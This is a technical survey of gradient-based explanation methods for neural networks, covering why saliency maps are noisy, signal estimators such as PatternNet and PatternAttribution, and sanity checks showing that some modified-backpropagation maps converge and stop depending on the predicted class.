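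*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) measured the graininess of maps by their average spatial frequency. SmoothGrad lowered this frequency by 27% for a simple convolutional network with ReLUs, by 6% for the deeper convolutional network ResNet-50, and by less than 1% for a vision transformer. For the simple network, maps from integrated gradients and LRP were only 1–2% grainier than the plain gradient, so almost all the graininess was already in the gradient. This measure would miss a distractor that varies smoothly across the image.

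SmoothGrad's cleaner map describes a slightly different model. The averaged gradient is the gradient of a smoothed version of the network, which outputs the original network's average over the noisy copies (Sarpong and Commey). *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that the gradient amplifies high-frequency features and that averaging suppresses them. In a variant of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients, a pixel can therefore look important at one noise level and unimportant at another. According to *AdaptGrad* (2024), SmoothGrad also introduces some noise of its own, because some noisy copies have pixel values outside the valid range.

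The noise may also accurately reflect what the network has learned. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained networks that differed only in how much they had rounded the ReLU's corner. The plain gradient of one of the smoother networks was 48% less grainy than that of the ordinary ReLU network, a larger reduction than SmoothGrad achieved. The researchers take graininess as a sign that a network relies on fine detail. The smoother networks were less accurate when trained to the end, which fits this view, although they may also have been harder to train. The ReLU's corner does not fully explain the noise, because a vision transformer with a smoother activation function had a slightly grainier gradient than one with ReLUs.

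Changing the training can also change the map. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) notes that networks often have sharper and sparser gradients after adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool them. The attribution method is the same in both cases, so part of the noise must depend on what the network learned. Smilkov and colleagues thought that training with random noise made the maps cleaner, but Mehrpanah and colleagues measured a negligible effect.

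*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) proves that in a newly initialized ReLU network with L layers, the gradients at two typical inputs have a correlation of only 1/2ᴸ. Each input activates half the neurons in a layer, but only a quarter of the neurons are active for both, so the proportion of shared paths halves with every layer. At 24 layers, the gradient varies with the input like white noise. Skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged, slow the decline to about 1/√L if the network also rescales its layers suitably.

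This is a weak explanation for noisy heat maps. The theorem compares gradients at different inputs, whereas the scores in a noisy map vary between neighbouring pixels of one input. The theorem also concerns untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. In the trained networks that Mehrpanah and colleagues examined, depth had little effect on graininess, and skip connections had only a slight effect.

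When a max-pooling layer passes a gradient back, it sends all of it to the largest value in each group and none to the others. Muzellec and colleagues found that this leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, and that average pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly, reduces it. The high frequencies increased similarly in an untrained ResNet-50, which has not learned to cancel anything, so this noise comes from the architecture. Muzellec and colleagues also found that the gradient predicted small changes in the output almost as well without its high frequencies. This suggests that much of the fine detail is irrelevant to the network, although a test with smooth changes to the image could not reveal a dependence on fine detail.

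Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* that gradient maps are noisy because networks fail to filter out irrelevant features, which pass through the ReLUs and so receive a gradient. They replaced a corner of every training image with a patch of random pixels, then trained a network on these images. Its accuracy hardly changed, but its gradient maps were not zero on the patch. This noise is different from a cancelled distractor, because random pixels unrelated to the rest of the image can't help a network subtract anything. An ideal network would therefore give them no weight. In a later comparison of methods, Kim and colleagues used the same patch in every image. A patch that never varies acts like a bias, so training does little to reduce its weights.

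In a second experiment, covering the object in the network's internal activations affected the classification much more than covering the background, yet features of both appeared to pass through the layers about equally often. Kim and colleagues judged this frequency by looking at examples and left measuring it to future work. Their remedy, RectGrad, blocks the gradient at every neuron where the product of activation and gradient falls below a threshold. It produced cleaner maps but has since failed a test on networks with randomized weights.

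These causes can all operate at once. Cancellation is certain in the linear example and likely in deep networks, but none of these experiments measures how much of a deep network's noise it accounts for. Measuring this would require images in which the distractor is known.

### When cancellation hides an effect

Cancellation can also make a score too small. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) studies this in language models, with the aim of finding the internal components responsible for a given behaviour. The reliable way is to replace a component's activation with its value on a reference prompt and run the model again, but a large model has too many components to test them all. Attribution patching instead estimates the effect by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient.

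A component can influence the output directly and indirectly, through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the total is 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and a component that matters looks negligible. The two effects are hidden because they are added into a single score, whereas the positive and negative terms in the image example belong to different features and stay visible in the map.

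To detect components whose effects cancel, Kramár and colleagues set the gradient through one layer at a time to zero and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Dropping a layer removes some of the indirect effect, which disrupts the cancellation. Among the components with the most significant corrections, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as one would expect if indirect effects had cancelled most of the direct ones. A third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

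## How can the signal be estimated from data?

Multiplying the weights by the signal s instead of the whole input x could keep the distractor out of a heat map. But a well-trained neuron gives the same output whatever the distractor is, so we can't tell from its output which part of the input was signal. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate the signal from many inputs. A signal estimator is a rule that takes an input x and returns an estimate ŝ = S(x). They treat the remainder, x − S(x), as the distractor.

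### One equation, many solutions

The estimate should account for the neuron's whole output, so w·ŝ = y. This is a single equation with as many unknowns as the neuron has inputs. Take any vector u for which w·u is not zero, even a random one, and the estimator

S(x) = u · y / (w·u)

satisfies it. In the two-dimensional example, with w = (1, −1), x = (2.5, 2) and an output of 0.5, the estimates (0.5, 0), (0, −0.5), (2.5, 2) and (100.5, 100) all qualify. Checking the remainder instead doesn't help, because w·(x − ŝ) is then zero automatically. It is the same freedom that deep Taylor decomposition has in choosing a root point.

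Since a distractor should carry no information about the output, Kindermans and colleagues score an estimator by how well a linear readout can recover the output from the remainder:

ρ(S) = 1 − max over v of corr(w·x, v·(x − S(x)))

The correlation is computed over a data set, and the maximum is taken over all weight vectors v with as many entries as x. Each v defines a linear neuron that receives only the remainder. Ordinary least-squares regression of y on the remainder gives the v whose output correlates best with y. A low ρ means that the estimated distractor still contains signal.

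For example, the rule S(x) = (0, −y) satisfies w·ŝ = y but puts the signal in the wrong feature. Since x₁ = y + ε and x₂ = ε, the remainder is (y + ε, y + ε). If y and ε have the same variance, its correlation with y is 0.71, so ρ = 0.29. The rule S(x) = (y, 0) leaves (ε, ε), which contains no information about y, so ρ = 1.

If the estimate always lies along one direction, so that S(x) = uy, then only one u achieves ρ = 1. Reaching ρ = 1 requires the best correlation to be zero, which happens only if every feature of x − uy has zero covariance with y. Solving for u gives u = cov[x, y] / var[y], the pattern that Haufe and colleagues derived for brain recordings.

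For other kinds of estimator, ρ has a loophole, which Harbecke, Schwarzenberg and Alt (2018), in *Learning Explanations from Language Data*, point out. It checks for signal in the remainder but not for distractor in the estimate. Their counterexample is

S_m(x) = s + m·d

which returns the true signal plus m times the distractor. The remainder is (1 − m)d, which is pure distractor, so ρ = 1 for every m. With m = 100, the estimate for the input (2.5, 2) would be (200.5, 200). With m = 1 the estimator returns the whole input, and there is no remainder to read anything from.

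Harbecke and colleagues propose a stricter criterion:

ρ′(S) = max over v₁ of corr(w·x, v₁·S(x)) − max over v₂ of corr(w·x, v₂·(x − S(x)))

They intend the new first term to measure how much noise the estimate still contains, but it doesn't. Choosing v₁ = w gives w·S_m(x) = y, which correlates perfectly with the output, so the first term is 1 whatever m is. For any estimator that satisfies w·S(x) = y, ρ′ therefore equals ρ. Measuring the remaining noise would require the reverse regression, which shows how much of the variation in the estimate the output can explain.

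### Identity, filter and pattern

Kindermans and colleagues compare four estimators. Three of them use the same formula for every input and give the following results for (2.5, 2). The values of ρ again assume that y and ε have equal variances.

| Estimator | Rule | Estimated signal | Attribution w ⊙ ŝ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, S_x | x | (2.5, 2) | (2.5, −2) | 1, because nothing remains |
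| Filter-based, S_w | w y / (w·w) | (0.25, −0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.55 |
| Linear, S_a | a y, with a = cov[x, y] / var[y] | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 1 |

All three attributions sum to 0.5. The identity estimator gives gradient times input. The filter-based estimator, which corresponds to the w²-rule, removes the large cancelling scores but assigns half of the output to x₂, because its shares depend only on the squared weights. Only the linear estimator gives x₂ a score of zero, because it is fitted to data in which x₂ doesn't vary with y.

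### Why a ReLU needs its own pattern

The linear estimator assumes that the signal has the same direction for every input. With a ReLU, however, the signal and the distractor can differ between inputs that activate the neuron and inputs that don't.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, and ε is a change in lighting that affects both. A spot of light of strength |y| falls on the first pixel if y is positive and on the second if y is negative. The values of y are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The weights (1, −1) extract y in both cases. When the neuron is active, the signal varies along (1, 0), and when it is inactive, along (0, −1). The linear estimator uses one direction for both cases, the average (0.5, −0.5). For the input (2.5, 2), it gives both pixels a score of 0.25, although the spot fell only on the first.

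The two-component estimator has a separate pattern for each side:

S_a±(x) = a₊ (w·x) if w·x > 0, and a₋ (w·x) otherwise

To derive a₊, let π₊ be the proportion of inputs that activate the neuron, and let E₊ and E₋ be averages over active and inactive inputs. The covariance between input and output then splits into two parts:

cov[x, y] = π₊(E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) + (1 − π₊)(E₋[xy] − E₋[x]E[y])

The covariance between signal and output, cov[s, y], splits in the same way. If only the signal varies with the output, the two covariances are equal. Kindermans and colleagues assume in addition that the parts are equal separately, which for active inputs means

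E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y] = E₊[sy] − E₊[s]E[y]

On the active side s = a₊y, so the right-hand side is a₊ times the number E₊[y²] − E₊[y]E[y]. Because y = w·x, multiplying the left-hand side by w gives the same number. Dividing by it leaves

a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) / (w·(E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]))

The denominator only scales a₊ so that w·a₊ = 1. The formula for a₋ is the same with E₋ in place of E₊. In the example with the spot of light, E[y] is zero and x₂ is unrelated to y among active inputs, so a₊ = (1, 0) and the attribution is (0.5, 0), as it should be.

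The formula subtracts the mean output over all inputs, E[y], rather than the mean over active inputs, E₊[y]. The numerator therefore equals the covariance among the active inputs plus a second term, E₊[x](E₊[y] − E[y]), which points along the average active input. This term keeps the difference between active and inactive inputs in the signal, but it also includes any distractor that doesn't average to zero.

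Kindermans and colleagues state that the two-component estimator reduces to the linear one when the relation between input and output is linear. This reduction holds if the distractor averages to zero. If ε in the original example averaged 1 and y were spread evenly between −1 and 1, the formula would give a₊ = (2.5, 1.5). An output of 0.5 would then give the scores (1.25, −0.75), so x₂ would again receive a nonzero score, while the linear estimator would still give (0.5, 0). In the hidden layers of a ReLU network the inputs are never negative, so their distractors are unlikely to average to zero.

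### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Both methods first learn a pattern for every neuron of a trained network, which adds one number for each weight. In one pass through a set of inputs, the program keeps running averages of x and xy over the inputs that activate the neuron, and of y over all inputs. In a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter at every position of the image, each position supplies a sample. The formula for a₊ uses these averages directly, without optimization. The inputs need no labels because the target is the neuron's own output.

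The steps for explaining a single prediction are those of ordinary backpropagation, with different weights:

1. Run the input through the network and record which ReLUs are active.
2. Start at the score of the chosen class, with the value of that score.
3. Go back through the layers, setting the backward value to zero at every inactive ReLU. Wherever the gradient would multiply by w, PatternNet multiplies by a₊ and PatternAttribution by w ⊙ a₊.
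4. Read off the values at the pixels.

PatternNet returns an estimate of the signal, which looks like a picture, while PatternAttribution returns a heat map of scores. The methods are so similar that *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) implements PatternAttribution by changing the parameters of PatternNet's backward pass. Once the patterns have been estimated, producing either output takes about as much computation as a gradient.

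PatternAttribution is also a form of deep Taylor decomposition, with the root point x₀ = x − a₊(w·x). This point satisfies w·x₀ = 0, because w·a₊ = 1. Inserting it into the rule for one neuron gives

r_below = (w ⊙ a₊) · r_above

The input x no longer appears in the expression. An active neuron always divides its relevance in the same proportions, whatever activated it, so an image affects the map only through the class score and which neurons are active.

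In PatternAttribution, the shares of one neuron add up to the relevance it received, but the heat map as a whole need not be complete. The method can assign a share to an inactive neuron in the layer below, since w ⊙ a₊ doesn't depend on that neuron's current output, and the inactive ReLU then sets this share to zero. The z-rule assigns no share to an inactive neuron because its output is zero.

Depth causes a different problem for PatternNet, whose estimate of the signal can change when the same function is computed with more layers. The earlier network copies x₁ and x₂ into two hidden neurons and subtracts the second from the first. If both hidden neurons are always active, the output neuron's pattern is (1, 0), so PatternNet passes an output of 0.5 back to the first hidden neuron alone. That neuron extracts x₁, including its noise. Since x₂ correlates with x₁, the neuron's pattern is (1,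 0.5) when y and ε have equal variances. PatternNet therefore returns (0.5, 0.25) at the input, although the signal is (0.5, 0). For a single neuron with weights (1, −1), which computes the same function, it returns the correct signal. PatternAttribution returns (0.5, 0) in both cases, because the first hidden neuron has a weight of zero on x₂.

If a hidden neuron's average output before the ReLU is zero or negative, the formula gives an a₊ with no negative entries. This is a concern in deeper networks, because a long product of nonnegative patterns tends towards the same direction whichever class it starts from.

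### Tests on VGG-16

Kindermans and colleagues tested the estimators on a pretrained VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers followed by 3 dense (fully connected) layers. They used images from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They fitted the patterns on the first half of the training images and the vectors v in the formula for ρ on the second half. They computed all results on the 50,000 validation images, which they had not used for fitting.

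Fitting the patterns took three to four hours on four GPUs, whereas training such a network takes days. Measuring ρ took longer. An exact regression for every neuron would have required too much computation, so each v was found by gradient descent, which took about 24 hours per estimator on a single GPU.

Random directions, the baseline, removed almost none of the correlation between remainder and output. The filter-based estimator removed some in the first layer, where filters and patterns are apparently similar, but was little better than random directions in higher layers. This is the evidence for the view that the weights of a deep network, too, mainly reflect the distractor. The linear and two-component estimators had much higher ρ in every layer. They were about equal in all but one of the convolutional layers, and the two-component estimator was better in the dense layers. The comparison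 did not include the identity estimator, for which ρ would have been meaningless.

The second experiment was the patch test described earlier, which erases 9 × 9 pixel patches in order of their scores and records how fast the network's confidence falls. Kindermans and colleagues erased 100 patches, one at a time, which is about a sixth of the image if the images are 224 pixels wide and high, as is usual for VGG-16.

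The two-component estimator, which PatternAttribution uses, clearly outperformed the identity and filter-based estimators. The linear estimator did worse than all three and beat only a random order of patches.

So an estimator that had nearly the best ρ in the convolutional layers gave a worse ranking than the filter-based estimator, whose ρ was close to random. Much of this follows from how the estimators are defined. The linear pattern makes the covariance between the remainder and w·x zero by definition. The two-component estimator also makes it zero, because it does so for active and inactive inputs separately. Apart from sampling error, both have ρ = 1, so ρ cannot be used to choose between them. In the example with the spot of light, the linear estimator leaves a remainder of ε + |y|/2 in each pixel. This remainder is uncorrelated with y, so ρ is perfect, but the estimate is wrong for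 every input that activates the neuron. The backward pass uses patterns only at active neurons, where these errors occur, and the errors can accumulate over 16 layers.

By the same reasoning, the linear estimator should not have done worse in the dense layers. Kindermans and colleagues attribute this to the ReLU, arguing that with a single pattern, information about whether the neuron fired stays in the remainder. A remainder can be uncorrelated with w·x and still correlate with the output after the ReLU, as ε + |y|/2 does. Their explanation therefore works if they measured ρ against the rectified output, but the formula doesn't use that output. Overfitting is another possible cause, since neurons in dense layers can have thousands of inputs.

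The criterion is thus useful for rejecting estimators, and it gives good reason to reject the filter, but it is much less useful for ranking those that pass.

The patch test is also biased, because it favors maps that find what the network uses, even when that isn't signal. In the two-dimensional example, x₂ contains no signal, but replacing it with its average changes the model's output because the model can no longer cancel the noise in x₁. A perfect estimate of the signal could therefore score lower on the test. The two-component estimator's clear lead shows that PatternAttribution finds patches that matter to VGG-16. It doesn't show whether a₊ is close to the true signal, which can't be tested on photographs because nobody knows which part of a photograph is signal for a given neuron.

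Kindermans and colleagues also compared maps by eye. The linear estimator produced dense maps and handled colour poorly, while PatternAttribution produced crisp maps. PatternNet's signal images resembled the original photographs, even though PatternNet doesn't use the additional rectification that DeConvNet and Guided Backprop apply in the backward pass. But resemblance to the input is weak evidence of a good estimator, since the identity estimator reproduces the input perfectly.

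### Combining patterns with integrated gradients

PatternAttribution depends on the gradient's ReLU switches, so it gives every feature a score of zero wherever the network's output has levelled off. Integrated gradients copes with such plateaus but not with distractors. Schwarzenberg and Castle combine the two in Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients:

rᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × the average of ∂⁽ᵖ⁾f/∂⁽ᵖ⁾xᵢ along the line from x̄ to x

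Here x̄ is the baseline, and ∂⁽ᵖ⁾ stands for a gradient computed with w ⊙ a₊ in place of w.

They test the combined method on the small network described earlier, whose output levels off at 1. For the input (4, 2), which combines a signal of 2 with ε = 2, integrated gradients gave (2, −1) from a baseline of zeros. PatternAttribution gives (0, 0) because the input is on the plateau. In the combined method, the learned patterns change the gradient to (1, 0) on the first half of the path, and the gradient is zero on the second half. The average is (0.5, 0), and multiplying it by the input gives scores of (2, 0).

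The method passes Schwarzenberg and Castle's test by giving x₁ a nonzero score and x₂ a score of zero. But the score of x₁ is still wrong. It doesn't equal the output, which is 1, so the attribution is no longer complete, and half of the score comes from the distractor in x₁. If ε were −2, the input would be (0, −2) and both scores would be zero, although the output would still be 1. The patterns determine which features get a score, but multiplying by xᵢ − x̄ᵢ makes the scores depend on the whole input again, as in gradient times input.

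Schwarzenberg and Castle tested the method on real images. They repeated the patch test on VGG-16 with all 50,000 validation images and compared the method with nine other gradient-based methods. The network's confidence fell fastest when this method ranked the patches.

PatternAttribution itself did less well than in the original experiment, where it was compared only with other signal estimators. It beat gradient times input and integrated gradients, but performed about as well as Guided Backprop, which is not fitted to data, and a variant of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients. Schwarzenberg and Castle caution that the results are definitive only for methods without adjustable settings, and that researchers disagree about whether the patch test measures quality well.

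### Beyond image classifiers

The formulas don't require the input to be an image. Harbecke and colleagues applied PatternAttribution to a convolutional network that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The network's F₁ score, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses, was 0.875. Each word enters such a network as a vector of numbers, so they summed the scores within each vector to get one score per word. In their examples, pairs of words with a clear sentiment received large scores, and common function words received almost none. The highlighted words always came in pairs, which is consistent with the network's filters spanning two words. Harbecke and colleagues call the explanations meaningful, but they judged them by reading and didn't compare them with any other method. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition*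 (2021) used both methods on a network that recognizes emotions from brain recordings.

Signal estimators are rarely used on current architectures. The formula for a₊ requires a fixed weight vector and a ReLU, whereas a transformer's attention layers combine their inputs with weights that depend on those inputs. Software support is also limited. The library iNNvestigate included PatternNet and PatternAttribution from the beginning, but its documentation, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, lists PatternNet as unavailable in version 2. A copy of the original code survives in another package (TimeXAI Group, *Source code for signxai.tf_signxai.methods_impl.innvestigate.tools.pattern*), but it stops with an error if the model contains a layer of an unsupported type. For its comparison with gradient attribution on language models, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) chose integrated gradients, gradient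 times input, expected gradients (which averages over many baselines) and a version of LRP adapted to attention, none of which learns a signal direction from data.

The distinction between filter and pattern has had more influence on the study of hidden layers. Researchers often represent a concept, such as a plaster in a photograph of skin, by a direction in a layer's activations. Traditionally, this direction is given by the weights of a linear classifier that detects the concept. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the pattern cov[activations, label] / var[label], which for a yes-or-no label points along the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. On three data sets with artificially controlled concepts, the pattern was closer to the true direction than the classifier's weights were in every convolutional layer of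 VGG-16, but the weights were better at detecting whether the concept was present. The conference version, Pahde (2025), also tests a vision transformer.

Two recent papers on language models make the same choice. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took internal states from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B while the models reasoned in writing. They inserted each state into a run in which the model had to answer at once, and labelled the state by whether that answer was correct. They then trained 150 linear classifiers to predict this label. The pattern and the difference between the class averages pointed in nearly the same direction, with a median cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle). The similarity between the weights and the pattern was only 0.30 for Llama and 0.23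 for Qwen. The weights also changed more than the pattern when a classifier was retrained on different questions. Between the two most different versions, the median similarity of the weights was 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen, while that of the patterns was 0.99.

Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore built directions for steering the models from averages rather than weights. For each question, they took the average of the states that led to the correct answer and subtracted half the average of those that didn't. Turning the model's state in this direction before it answered raised Llama's mean accuracy from 46% to 85%. But each direction was specific to one question, and a direction averaged over all the questions of a task left the accuracy at 46%, so the result doesn't show that patterns steer better than weights.

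*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces which parts of a language model produce a concept's direction in its activations. It uses the difference between class averages as the direction, on the grounds that this difference has more causal influence on the model's outputs than the weights of a logistic regression. To measure how accurately the activations reveal the concept, it multiplies the difference by an inverse covariance matrix, which turns the pattern back into a filter.

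## Do cleaner heat maps still explain the network's decision?

PatternAttribution, Guided Backprop and several LRP rules give cleaner heat maps than the gradient. They are all forms of modified backpropagation, which replaces the gradient with another rule in the backward pass. The new rule may clean the map by leaving out the distractor, but it may also leave out whatever distinguishes one decision from another. The map would then look much the same whatever the network decided.

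### Changing the network or the class

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed destroying what a network has learned to see whether its heat maps change. In their parameter-randomization test, they compute a heat map for a trained network, replace some of its weights with random numbers, and compute the map for the same image again. The cascading version randomizes the output layer first, then adds one layer at a time until it reaches the input. Another version randomizes a single layer and leaves the rest as trained. If a map stays the same while the predictions turn into nonsense, it can't help anyone find errors in the network.

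The gradient passed, as did Grad-CAM, which weights the activations of the last convolutional layer by their gradients. Guided Backprop failed because its maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was randomized. This result was partly due to a bug. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) confirmed that the code had kept the maps constant even after randomizing the early layers. It also found that, with correct code, the maps were still insensitive to the later layers.

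After several blocks of Inception V3 were randomized, maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird, and the sizes of their scores still correlated with the original ones. But when the comparison included signs, the correlation fell to zero almost at once. An outline can survive because both methods multiply by the input, which randomization doesn't change.

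Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly permuted labels. Such a network can memorize its training images, reaching over 95% accuracy on them, but does no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, much as it would for a network trained on the correct labels.

The random-logit test of Sixt and colleagues keeps the network unchanged and compares the map for the correct class's logit (its score before the softmax) with the map for a random class's logit. For one photograph, they compared the z⁺-rule's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on VGG-16. After they rescaled both maps to run from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of the difference (the sum of its absolute values) was only 0.000371.

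### Why the starting point stops mattering

The z⁺-rule distributes relevance in proportion to positive contributions only:

rᵢ = Σⱼ [ (xᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ (xₖwₖⱼ)⁺ ] · rⱼ

Here (·)⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero. The factors in square brackets are never negative. For each layer, they form a matrix Z, in which each column lists the shares of relevance that one upper neuron passes down. The whole backward pass is the product Z₁Z₂…Zₙv, where Z₁ belongs to the layer nearest the input and v, the relevance at the top, is the only term that depends on the class.

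Suppose that every layer has two neurons. The first upper neuron passes 80% of its relevance to the first lower neuron and 20% to the second, while the second upper neuron passes on 40% and 60%:

Z = | 0.8  0.4 |
    | 0.2  0.6 |

If all the relevance for "cat" starts at the first neuron and all the relevance for "dog" at the second, the two maps develop as follows:

| Layers | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" | Angle between them |
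|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.6) | 42° |
| 2 | (0.72, 0.28) | (0.56, 0.44) | 17° |
| 3 | (0.688, 0.312) | (0.624, 0.376) | 7° |
| 5 | (0.670, 0.330) | (0.660, 0.340) | 1° |
| 10 | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.667, 0.333) | 0.01° |

The two columns of Z₁ are arrows that bound a cone. Multiplying Z₁ by another non-negative matrix produces sums of these arrows with non-negative weights, which always lie within the cone. If the matrix mixes the arrows, the new columns lie strictly inside the cone, so it narrows with every layer until only a single direction remains.

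A matrix whose columns all point in the same direction has rank 1, which means that it is the product of a column c and a row γᵀ. Applying it to any starting vector v gives

cγᵀv = (γ·v) c

The starting vector affects the result only through the single number γ·v. The last layer, which determines the decision, can therefore strengthen or weaken the whole map or flip its sign, but it can't move relevance from one pixel to another. Plotting software usually rescales each map to fill the colour range, which removes even the difference in strength. Checking completeness doesn't reveal the problem, because in the example every map sums to 1 at every depth.

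Sixt and colleagues prove convergence for an infinite product of non-negative matrices that approach a limit, provided the limit has no column of zeros and no two orthogonal columns. Non-negative columns are orthogonal if there is no row in which both are nonzero, as happens when two upper neurons pass their relevance to entirely different lower neurons. In convolutional layers, distant positions share no inputs, so convergence is at first local and spreads across the image only as the filters' fields of view overlap.

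We can conclude little about a 16-layer network from an infinite product, so Sixt and colleagues also simulated chains of random matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers. The products of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, even with half of the matrices' entries set to zero. After seven multiplications, the columns of the product were equal to within the computer's rounding error.

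Negative entries can prevent this convergence. For example, if each layer's matrix has columns (0.8, 0.2) and (−0.2, 0.8), it rotates every vector by the same angle and shrinks it by the same factor, so the maps for "cat" and "dog" stay at right angles at any depth. But in the simulations, chains with sufficiently weak negative parts still converged.

### Which rules converge

The theorem applies directly to the z⁺-rule and to deep Taylor decomposition, which uses the z⁺-rule after every ReLU and other non-negative rules elsewhere. The αβ-rule of LRP multiplies the positive shares by α and subtracts the negative shares times β. It reduces to the z⁺-rule when α = 1 and β = 0. With larger values of α and β, its matrices contain negative entries, so the theorem doesn't apply and convergence can only be tested by measurement.

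The theorem doesn't apply to Guided Backprop, DeConvNet or RectGrad, because they choose which backward values to set to zero based on the values themselves, so the backward pass is no longer a product of fixed matrices. RectGrad removes the most, with a recommended setting that sets the lowest 98% to zero. Sixt and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Nie, Zhang and Patel, who concluded that Guided Backprop partly reconstructs the input.

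**PatternNet.** The pattern of a neuron with filter weights w points along Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of its inputs. Power iteration, a standard way to find the direction of greatest variance, repeatedly multiplies a vector by Σ and rescales it. Computing a pattern is therefore like one step of power iteration starting from the filter. In the two-dimensional example, with equal variances for y and ε, the filters (1, −1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) point at −45°, 0° and 90°. Their patterns, (1, 0), (1, 0.5) and (1, 1), point at 0°, 27° and 45°, so one step narrows the range of directions from 135° to 45°.

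In VGG-16, the largest singular value of the pattern matrix was more than six times the second largest in almost every layer. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. The argument is inexact because Sixt and colleagues leave out the term along the average active input that the formula of Kindermans and colleagues adds to the covariance. This term probably makes the patterns in hidden layers even more alike.

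Sixt and colleagues concede that converging on one direction may be desirable for PatternNet if that direction is the signal. But power iteration finds the direction of greatest variance, whatever causes it. If the noise in the example is much stronger than y, this direction is close to (1, 1), the distractor. A network with a thousand classes should also have more than one signal.

No available theorem covers PatternAttribution's product w ⊙ a₊, so Sixt and colleagues rely on measurements. The first singular value was considerably more dominant than for the weights alone, and in some layers the dominant directions of neighbouring matrices were also better aligned. They measured only one set of patterns, so patterns from other data or another network might behave differently.

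DeepLIFT propagates differences from a baseline and tracks positive and negative relevance separately. At a linear layer, an input that has increased relative to the baseline receives positive relevance through its positive weights and negative relevance through its negative weights. The two kinds of relevance mix at every layer, so neither is confined to a cone. To check this explanation, Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing. Positive relevance then passed through a chain of non-negative matrices. Negative relevance did too, because the product of two matrices without positive entries has no negative entries. As predicted, this version converged.

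A newer method illustrates the same point. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) rewrite a ReLU network as the difference between two networks with only non-negative weights. The gradients of these two networks grow very large with depth, so Zimmermann and Loho subtract an offset set by α. The gradients are unchanged at α = 0 and become a multiple of the ordinary gradient at α = 0.5. The paper's gradient-based maps use α = 0.4, which is much closer to the ordinary gradient. The offset was introduced for numerical stability, but it also brings back negative entries.

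### Measuring the convergence

Sixt and colleagues tested the methods on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a network with four convolutional and two dense layers that they had trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They used 200 validation images. They compared maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is based on the local averages, variances and covariance of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. Since randomizing the last layer can flip a map's sign, they repeated each comparison with one map inverted and kept the higher value.

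In the random-logit test, the converging methods had an SSIM very close to 1, so their maps for the correct and the random class were almost identical. The other methods had values between 0.4 and 0.8. Cascading randomization split the methods the same way, and the SSIM of the converging methods stayed close to 1 even after some convolutional layers had become random.

A third measurement, cosine similarity convergence, shows where in the network the information disappears. Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two random vectors, propagated both downwards, and computed the cosine of the angle between the results at each layer. Using five random vectors per image gave them 1,000 paths. The median cosine rose to at least 0.99 for all methods except DeepLIFT and the z-rule, which is equivalent to gradient times input. The z⁺-rule and PatternNet converged fastest.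 PatternAttribution converged more slowly, but still exponentially. Even in the small network, the z⁺-rule's cosine differed from 1 by less than a millionth.

The αβ-rule converged with its usual setting of α = 2 and β = 1. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less on VGG-16, but its maps were noisier. At least in this family of rules, cleaner maps contained less information about the class.

Cosine similarity can exaggerate how alike two maps are if neither contains negative values. For example, two long lists of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a small vision transformer and found a cosine of 0.963 between one method's maps before and after full randomization, even though the top-scoring 10% of patches overlapped no more than expected by chance. This objection applies less to the results of Sixt and colleagues, because their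 similarities are much closer to 1 and SSIM gives the same two groups.

### Restoring the class

Composite LRP uses different rules in different layers. A common version applies the z-rule to the dense layers at the top and the z⁺-rule or another αβ-rule to the convolutional layers below. The maps then change with the class, but Sixt and colleagues found that on VGG-16 the change consists mostly of brightening and dimming whole areas. The dense layers can still determine how much relevance each position of the last convolutional layer receives, but the convergence begins below that layer, so they have little influence on the detail within each area. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, compare this to scaling a fixed map on a grid of 8 × 8 cells. Composite LRP did not make the maps depend on the class on ResNet-50, because that network averages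 over all positions before its only dense layer, so every position receives the same gradient.

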